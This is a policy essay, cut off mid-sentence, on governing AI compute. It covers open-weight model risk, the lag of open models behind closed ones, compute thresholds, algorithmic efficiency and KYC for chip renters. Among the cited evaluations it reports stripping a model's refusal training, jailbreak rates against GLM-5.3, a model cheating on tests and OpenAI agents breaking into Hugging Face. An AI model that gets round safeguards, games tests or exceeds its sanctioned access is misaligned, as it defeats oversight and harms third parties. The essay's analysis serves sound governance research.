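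The burden on sellers would also be considerable. When the Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments on its 2022 chip controls, one respondent complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them. The respondent predicted that smaller firms would either not know whether they were complying or turn away lawful customers to be safe. The bureau disagreed that the rules were so complex but simplified them anyway. Those rules apply mainly to exporters, and a duty on every shop that sells graphics cards would cover many more firms that have no such specialists.

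The case for concern is that open models running on home computers lag only briefly behind the frontier. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that any frontier capability would probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. If an open model with the same ability reaches home computers the following year, those measures will have done little more than given society a year to prepare.

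The risk from home computers depends partly on how much computing power the harm requires. Flooding a country with personalised propaganda might take thousands of copies of a model, which would still require a data centre or a large pool of machines. Advice on making a weapon might take one copy and an evening. Home computers therefore matter far more for weapons advice, provided that a model small enough to run on them can give useful help. General benchmarks are not enough to show this, because a model can do well on science questions and still give poor practical guidance.

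There is little evidence of harm so far, but the available evidence mostly concerns systems that don't run on consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model from Anthropic. If the lag of 6 to 12 months holds, models that match Fable 5 on benchmarks will start to fit on gaming cards between December 2026 and June 2027. The polls were too early to measure the effects of those models.

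## Open-weight models after release

Two servers can run even the largest open-weight models, though training one may take thousands of chips. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall the copies, so oversight has to cover the people who run them.

### Why inference is harder to restrain than training

Barnett uses this difference to argue that governments should stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. In the regime he describes, they would move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres and ban training above a compute threshold. Barnett's institute has proposed an agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require training runs above 10²² FLOP to be declared, according to Ruiloba Portilla (2026) in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Barnett would let people keep running today's models because he does not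 consider them catastrophically dangerous.

If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model despite oversight, monitoring large training runs would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor inference on every cluster that could hold a copy, including small ones. They could do this by looking for forbidden work, such as weapons design, or by verifying that chips run only approved models.

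Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove that no copy remains. Ordinary training produces many copies, since developers spread the weights over many chips and save the model repeatedly. Someone at the company could also have taken a copy before the inspectors arrived. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading, but they could not be sure of it. Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using a model once thousands of them have downloaded it and it can run on an unmonitored cluster.

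### How much hardware misuse takes

Barnett's point about copies is hard to dispute. His point about hardware is true of a single copy, but one copy may not be enough to do serious harm.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord expects open-weight models to matter somewhat less if developers come to rely on using much more compute for each answer. Anyone who downloads such a model gets the weights for free but still needs the chips to run it. Barnett accepts a version of this argument. He says that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of compute, people may be able to run it that way only on large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring.

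So far, though, cyberattacks have used little computing power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a controlled test from October 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Mozilla had published security fixes for its Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. At $2 per chip per hour, $1,000 rents one H100 for 500 hours, or two eight-chip servers for about 31 hours. The comparison is rough because companies selling access to a model serve many customers at once and use their chips more efficiently than a lone user would. But even if a lone user needed ten times as long, no compute threshold in force would apply.

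A model can also become more capable after release without changes to its weights. Goemans (2026) distinguishes three sources of such gains: more compute per task, better software around the model, and access to restricted assets such as biological data. He argues that rules aimed at the model itself become less effective as these gains grow. A safety test of an open model at release may therefore underestimate what people will do with the model a year later, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

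Extra compute doesn't always help, however. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let models use up to 100 million tokens on a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, kept pace with a leading closed model for the first 11 of 32 steps and then got stuck.

Barnett's argument therefore holds best for harms that need only one copy of a model. It also depends on someone eventually releasing a catastrophically dangerous model, which he thinks has not happened yet.

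### Four ways to use an open model

Two people can use the same open-weight model while leaving very different traces. What matters is who operates the chips.

| Way of using the model | Who operates the chips | What that company can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer, or a cloud company working for it | The account, every request and every answer | Block requests, close accounts, change the safeguards |
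| A third-party host | A company that has downloaded the weights and sells access | The same, if it keeps records | The same, if it chooses to |
| Rented chips | A compute provider | Who pays, how many chips they use and how much data they exchange | Cut off the customer |
| One's own hardware | The user | No company is involved | Nothing |

When people use an open model through its developer, the developer can oversee that use much as it would with a closed model. It can notice that somebody is asking for help with an attack and stop answering. But this may not help American or European authorities, because the developers of many leading open models are Chinese and those authorities can't count on their cooperation.

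Third-party hosts are often easier for regulators to reach than a model's developer. Epoch AI's table of models includes versions of Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 hosted by Together and Fireworks, two American companies. A host receives the text of each request, so it could filter requests and ban users. But some hosts promise not to store customers' data, so they have little to search afterwards. None of the developer laws clearly requires a host to look for misuse, and a strict host may lose customers to a lax one.

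A customer who rents bare machines and installs the model on them is much harder to oversee. Sixteen H100s rent for about $770 a day, an unremarkable order for a rental company. With the methods Heim and colleagues describe, the provider can probably tell that the customer is running a model, but not for what purpose. The provider is mainly useful in an investigation, because it can tell the police who rented the machines if it checked the customer's identity.

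When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no outside party monitors what it does. The seller may know who bought the servers, the victim of an attack may notice unusual traffic, and police can seize the machine if they find it. Oversight therefore depends on ordinary investigation, usually after the harm has begun.

Rules on companies that run models can therefore cover misuse through a developer or host, and know-your-customer checks can partly cover misuse on rented chips. But an attacker who expects to be watched on one route can move to the next with some money and technical effort.

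### How far open models are behind

The lag between closed and open models gives society some time to prepare. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe one use of such a delay in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Their employer, Anthropic, at first gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

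Epoch AI's average lag of four months covers January to late May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind had not been significantly better. The scores come from an index that combines many benchmarks. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations.

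This test of whether an open model has caught up with a closed one is generous. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The lag also looks shorter than it is because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and because the index can't include closed models that companies have not released.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks testing particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it.

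AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than a lag of 4 to 7 months suggests, falling short of a seven-month-old closed model that had not been a leader in hacking. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of these tests and can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

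The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and got similar results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer Epoch AI figure for GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
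| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Just under 7 months, and more than 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | Open models generally | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

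The July and October cyber figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap is widening. The general figure from May may be out of date. The highest score on Epoch AI's index was about 159 then, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 174.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when closed models improve suddenly. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running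 code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it 20 times on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites these results as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat.

GLM-5.3 weakens that argument. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier, did so in 56. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in the comparison, but other testers also found a large improvement. GLM-5.3 completed three of the security company Irregular's 13 realistic attack scenarios at least once (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It had first seen similar progress in a closed model released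 in December 2025.

Irregular also found that memorisation may make some cyber benchmarks less reliable. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. Code that the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Closed models also used memorised code, so it's unclear whether memorisation makes open models' lag behind them look longer or shorter.

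Open models came out ahead in one recent test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in newly built web applications, more per run than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The security firm that ran the test used its own agent software, gave each model only three runs and included no Anthropic model. Most evidence still suggests that open models lag by roughly four to seven months.

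### Fine-tuning and altered models

Companies often fine-tune an open model for their own work. Users can also change its weights to weaken the training that makes it decline harmful requests. AISI describes this training as often easy to reverse.

Anthropic researchers spent about 2,200 chip-hours and $4,400 to produce an altered version of GLM-5.3, according to ITmedia's Japanese news article *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The altered version refused only about 3%, 2% and 12% of the harmful requests in three standard test sets. It did as well as the original on scientific questions and lost at most a few per cent on some cyber tests.

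If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, the alteration took:

2,200 × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

Sixteen chips could do that in about six days. The computing power required is less than a thirtieth of the EU's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, so a threshold low enough to cover such work would also cover much ordinary research.

Users may not need to alter a model's weights to get past its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, with the highest rate on the altered version. The same attacks did not succeed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Altering weights is therefore most dangerous for an open model that its developer has made safer than GLM-5.3, because users can undo that work.

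Further training can also add abilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from *post-training*, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour. In one of Anthropic's tests, on taking control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and GLM-5.2 in none. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another company with enough skill and compute could have tried to make the same improvement. It is unclear how much compute Z.ai needed.

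### How the law treats open and modified models

The EU's AI Act exempts some developers of open-weight models from part of their duties. The exemption applies if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. These developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

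Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model with published weights does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or restricts companies above a certain number of users, or if the developer charges for access.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the provider of an open model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or of one that the Commission designates, has the same duties as the provider of a closed one. Few leading open models seem to reach the compute threshold. Epoch AI's table gives estimates between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for six prominent ones from July 2025 to January 2026 (DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, the largest Qwen3, gpt-oss-120B and Kimi K2.5). OpenAI's closed GPT-5 has a more speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table gives no figures for newer open models such as Kimi K2.6, which may have taken more compute to train.

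For people who modify a model, the Commission uses a test based on compute. A modifier becomes the developer of a new general-purpose model, in the eyes of the law, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be:

(4 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The fine-tuning step for Tülu 405B took about 27,000 times less compute. If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original model took, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. On the estimate above, Anthropic's alteration of GLM-5.3 would be about a tenth of the lower limit.

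Under this test, thousands of small firms that adapt models are exempt from duties meant for large developers. Someone who removes a model's safeguards will also almost never have a developer's duties under the Act, though criminal law still applies to what that person does with the modified model.

American rules are no stricter on open models. California's law covers both open and closed models, but only above its higher threshold. A voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

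### What defenders of open release say

The first argument for open models is that they give users control, including over their privacy. An open model can't change overnight or disappear because its developer has lost interest. Researchers can also study its internal workings, and AISI staff use open weights for some of their safety research.

Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. In AISI's tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with either of two closed Claude models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A small organisation that can't afford to test its software with the leading closed models may be able to use an open one, but the low price also helps attackers.

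Supporters of open models argue that protection against cyberattacks should be as widespread as the threat. The model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, considers this overstated. He told The Next Web that hospitals, unlike criminals, cannot change tactics in a week.

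The Firefox test supports one of Papadatos's points, that an attacker can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, while users remain exposed until they receive the update. A defender with the same model gains little unless the update also arrives faster. But the Hugging Face breach counts against the idea that closed models are safe because their developers control them, since the agents that broke in belonged to OpenAI and were running in its own evaluation.

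### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the harm that a model's release makes possible beyond what people could already cause with closed models, earlier open models, the internet and their own skills. The idea is useful because almost any tool can contribute to harm. A model that only repeats textbook information about viruses adds little risk, even if its answers sound alarming.

The significance of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox depends heavily on what they are compared with. Skilled human attackers have long studied published fixes, so compared with an expert's work, the attacks are remarkable mainly for their low cost. They could matter a great deal if $1,000 lets many more people do the same. How much GLM-5.3 adds to what attackers can already do with closed models depends mainly on how well those models' safeguards work. If attackers can easily get around them, an open model of equal ability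 adds little. Anthropic's results suggest that its safeguards hold against simple techniques, in which case GLM-5.3 adds quite a lot, but a company's tests of its own product need independent confirmation.

The baseline for comparison also shifts over time. Once GLM-5.3 is public, a slightly better open model poses only a small marginal risk, because attackers already have something nearly as good. Developers can make the same argument for the next model. A series of releases could then increase the danger considerably, even though each looked harmless compared with the one before. Comparing every release with what was available on a fixed date would avoid this, but it would penalise a new model for abilities that are already widespread and that no regulator can now take away.

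Existing evidence can't settle how much risk open-weight models add. AISI's tests show what models can do in simulated networks without defenders, and the polls on cyber incidents are too coarse to separate open models from closed ones. Better evidence would have to come from comparing people who have an open model with similar people who have only the alternatives, on tasks close to a real attack. Even clear results would come too late to change the decision to release a model that is already published, but they could inform the next release decision.

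## Is it enough to oversee the largest providers?

Small clusters, home computers and published weights all escape oversight to some degree. A government might still accept these gaps if it kept a close watch on the companies with the most compute. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in the models that take the most compute to train.
2. Only a few companies have that much compute, and governments can see who they are.
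3. By the time anyone else can get the same capabilities, society has had time to prepare.

If all three are true, the gaps are tolerable, because governments will already have seen anything that comes through them. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make a careful case for much of this argument and conclude that overseeing the largest investors in compute helps to address the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

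### Why efficiency also helps the largest developers

The cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. Training a program to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This might suggest that large companies are losing their lead.

Pilz and colleagues argue that they need not be, because a gain in efficiency has two effects. The *access effect* lets more people reach a given level of performance, since it now costs less. The *performance effect* gives everyone a better model for the same money, including the company that already had the best one. In symbols:

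performance = *a*(*h*(investment))

Here *h* converts dollars into operations and depends on the price and speed of chips. The function *a* converts operations into performance and depends on the algorithms. Both improve over time, so performance rises at every level of investment.

Suppose a large developer trains the first model that can find serious software flaws. A few years later a medium-sized company can afford to train one as good, and eventually a hobbyist can. By then the large developer has a much stronger model, which it can use to find the flaws first. The leading developers have also increased their spending faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leading developers also increasingly keep their methods secret, so they may benefit from a better algorithm long before their competitors.

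The lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the richest company would gain almost nothing from a better program. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, smaller developers will catch up, and the leader will no longer have a stronger model to defend with. But the leader may still have far more chips, and could run many more copies of its model.

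### Where dangerous capabilities appear first

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) disputes the link between compute and danger on the grounds that small models now often beat much larger ones. On a public ranking of open models, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker credits better data and training methods. She adds that no government has explained why it set its threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

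These comparisons are a problem for thresholds, but they don't refute the claim that large models reach a given capability first. Aya 23 came out after BLOOM, and by then models much larger than either were more capable than both. Training compute also depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, and a small model may train on far more text. A counterexample would be a small model that could do something dangerous before any large model could.

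*Distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, explains some of the progress of small models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. But somebody has to train the stronger model first, so distillation helps others catch up with the frontier without taking them past it. This shortens the time available to prepare more than it changes who leads.

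Distillation can also produce a capable model that falls below a compute threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a model nearly as capable as its teacher that takes less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The law firm adds that the EU's AI Act could still cover such a model based on benchmark results. The developer of a closed model can try to stop others from collecting its outputs in bulk, but nobody can prevent this once a model's weights are public.

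Longer inference causes a similar problem, since a model that uses more compute on each answer may match one that took more compute to train. Epoch AI lists an estimate that individual improvements made after the main training usually raise performance as much as 5 to 30 times the training compute would. With a 30-fold gain, a model trained with a third of the EU's compute threshold would perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold.

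*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that this could break the whole approach of training thresholds, but it also says that models reach plateaus where extra computing time stops helping, and that getting past one takes researchers substantial work. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might be unable to use most of it. Counting inference towards the threshold would be awkward, because the total would depend on how people use the model. Still, the largest developers can apply the same techniques to stronger models and have the most chips to run them on, so longer inference gives small developers no obvious way to reach a new capability first.

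Specialised biological models are the clearest exception. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training an early version of AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could do in about three days. They warn that models predicting how a virus's proteins interact with its host could significantly help someone develop a weapon. A university laboratory could train a model of that size, and overseeing the largest companies would not reveal it. Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

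That threshold did not work well either, in Hooker's account. The protein model xTrimoPGLM used about six times the threshold, which 500 H100s could supply in five weeks, and many others were within a factor of ten below it. None of them seemed clearly more dangerous than earlier models. Yet the threshold probably did not apply to Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model that could work with biological sequences but had trained mostly on other material. Compute is a poor guide to biological risk because it can overstate or understate it, and a regulator would learn more from a model's training data and capabilities.

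For general-purpose models, combining compute thresholds with capability tests is a good answer to Hooker's objections. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, treat thresholds as one tool among many and capability tests as a supplement. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes that developers test every model above a threshold for dangerous capabilities, and that governments restrict only the models found to have them. Testing every new model instead would require thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of models that nobody has reason to fear, and many start-ups could not afford them.

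### How fast the compute requirement falls

A filter of this kind depends on dangerous models staying above it. How long they do so depends on how quickly developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. If the requirement falls by a constant factor each year, the time for a hundredfold fall is:

years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly factor)

A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 10²³ FLOP after about four years if the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, and after two years if the factor is 10. That would reduce the hardware needed for a year-long run from about 800 H100s to a single server with eight. Cheaper chips shorten the wait for anyone with a fixed budget. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which would cut the four years to about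 three and a half.

The best-known estimate, 3 times a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*):

error = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵅ + *B* ÷ *D*ᵝ

*E* is the error that remains however large the model and its data become, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to real models. The calculation assumes that better methods make each parameter and token count for more every year, and uses the rate of improvement that best fits models from 2012 to 2023. One weakness is that it treats all developers as equally efficient at any given time, which they aren't. Epoch AI reports a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

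Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of:

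e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the model family. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give a factor of 20.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also published, gives the highest estimate. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher took the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and the average, using weights that Scher chose, was 57-fold. Leaving out the score of 45, where the line implies an absurd 30,000-fold fall a year, lowers the average to about 25-fold. Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method as a check on their main result and considered the method unreliable.

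| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range given | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | 10 | 2 to 400 | 2 years |
| Scher, median | 16 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | 1.7 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 57 | as above | 1.1 years |

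Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. The 2024 estimate covers only the main stage of training and ends before reasoning models appeared. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main calculation, while Scher included them. Scher also counts gains in recent models that come partly from longer inference. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models outperformed another released seven and a half months earlier and took about a tenth of the compute to train. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction a year, but the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run. Newer models may also do better on benchmarks because their developers tuned them for those tests.

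Scher's question is more useful for oversight, because a regulator wants to know how soon somebody else can reproduce a capability, and the imitator is free to learn from the leader's model. The estimate of 3 is therefore probably too low for this purpose. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that are all about 3 or 4 but have different bases: the halving time from the 2024 study, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the falling price of using models.

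Anson Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and guessed 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That guess is reasonable to plan with, but it isn't a measurement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the pace could increase if AI systems take over much of the research.

Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to a model design called the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data. Both help more at larger scales. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating this pattern to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though the experiments stopped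 at 10¹⁸.

If this is right, the largest developers gain most from such advances, which would fit Pilz and colleagues' argument. Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for a large part of the rest. Good data probably helps small developers too, especially when a stronger model produced it.

### How many companies have enough compute

Since five companies own most of the world's AI chips, a government can identify nearly everyone who could train a frontier model. However, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. One company can release many models, so there would be fewer developers than models, but still more than a few.

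Dean Ball's article in Hyperdimensional argues that a fixed compute threshold will cover more and more start-ups as compute gets cheaper, but that raising it would exempt models with the same capabilities that worried governments before. Ball's example is that 18 months after GPT-4 came out, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks.

Hooker would adjust the threshold automatically so that it always caught a set percentage of each year's models, and would combine compute with several measures of performance. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy summary of her essay published by Cohere, the AI company where she led a research group, also recommends clearer rules for counting FLOP. Transformer prefers a threshold that rises slowly, so that only the largest developers have to test their models.

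Either approach would probably catch the first model with a new dangerous capability, but would miss an equally dangerous one three years later. Transformer's article explicitly leaves this problem aside. A government should raise its thresholds over time if it wants to know when a danger first appears, but has to lower them if it wants to follow the danger as it spreads. Those who argue for watching only the largest companies assume that detecting the first appearance is enough, which is true only if society is ready by the time the capability spreads.

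### Whether society has time to prepare

The delay before others have access to a comparable model is much shorter than the two to four years it takes for the compute requirement to fall a hundredfold, because few people need to train a model themselves. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. Their developers also use large clusters, so they don't have to wait for the requirement to fall. If someone steals a model, there may be no delay.

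Preparation also can't begin until somebody notices the capability. Developers' tests may miss some dangerous capabilities, which are then discovered only after the public, including people with bad intentions, has started using the model. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to make large developers test thoroughly and share what they find.

A delay of months can be long enough to do something useful, as defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview showed. It helps less when updates reach users slowly, as in the Firefox test, but software companies can speed up their updates. The case for relying on the delay therefore looks strongest in cybersecurity.

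A lead in AI offers much less protection in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A lead of several years would help little if the leader could not use it to build a defence. For capabilities that strongly favour the attacker, Pilz and colleagues want governments to act early and develop ways to restrict their spread. So even they do not think that overseeing the largest companies is enough for every kind of danger.

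### The closing window

Barnett draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same trend. He wants governments to be able to ban dangerous training, but as training methods became more efficient, governments would have to keep lowering the amount of compute they permit, and dangerous training would increasingly fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, he thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

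To estimate when that might happen, suppose a dangerous capability first takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train. On generous assumptions, an RTX 5090 performs about 5.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. If the compute required fell threefold each year, the card could train such a model in a year after about 11 years of progress. If it fell tenfold each year, the wait would be a little over five years, and if it fell sixtyfold, about three. These estimates extrapolate the trend far beyond the evidence, and gains that depend on scale would help a single card little. But a cluster of a few hundred chips would be able to train such a model much sooner.

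Barnett argues, without relying on a particular date, that nobody will recognise the last moment for action. He says researchers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, or how many untracked chips would be too many. Most of the losses are also hard to reverse. Smuggled chips are difficult to recover, and he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to undo. He recommends acting while the burden is small, with measures that wouldn't stop anyone from training a model today: tracking existing chips, requiring developers to report capabilities, and steering small buyers towards renting chips instead of owning them.

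The best argument that overseeing the largest providers is enough for now rests on the performance effect. If the largest developers still reach each danger first, a government that watches them will get a warning while small clusters are years behind, and can tighten its rules then. Waiting also avoids restricting a lot of harmless work. Barnett himself expects that restraining AI for more than a few months would require limits on research as well as on chips, which would be a heavy burden to impose before anyone has seen the danger.

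But the reply holds only if a warning leaves time to act. A government would need time to set up new powers to track chips or inspect data centres, and the chips already sold would be no easier to find. The warning also has to come from a model that its developer has kept secure. If the first dangerous model has public weights, the capability will spread as soon as anyone discovers it.

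## Identity checks and certification for compute providers

A government that wants information about more than the few largest owners of AI chips could start with the smaller companies that rent chips out. It could require them to register, identify their customers, monitor how much computing each customer does, or get certified against a set of standards. Each measure gives a regulator different information.

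| Measure | What the regulator learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Which firms rent out chips | Who their customers are |
| KYC checks | Who a customer is and who owns it | What the customer does with the chips |
| Workload monitoring | How much compute a customer uses, and probably whether it is training or running a model | What the model is for |
| Certification | That a provider met certain standards when the authority reviewed it | What its customers are doing now |

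Suppose someone rents two eight-chip servers for a week, runs an open-weight model on them and uses it to attack a company. The police could use a register to find out which firms to ask. KYC checks would give them the customer's name, unless the customer had used a false one. Workload monitoring would show only that the two servers were running a model, as many harmless customers' servers do. A certified firm would be more likely to have kept records. The prospect of being identified might also deter some people.

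### A KYC scheme, step by step

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the checks that American banks make against money laundering. The scheme is for frontier models. The government would set a threshold in total operations, at about the level of the most capable models at the time, and review it regularly.

The provider would keep a running total for each customer by converting the chip-hours on its bills into operations. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, as in California's law, and the provider assumed that H100s run at 40% of their peak speed, a customer would reach it after:

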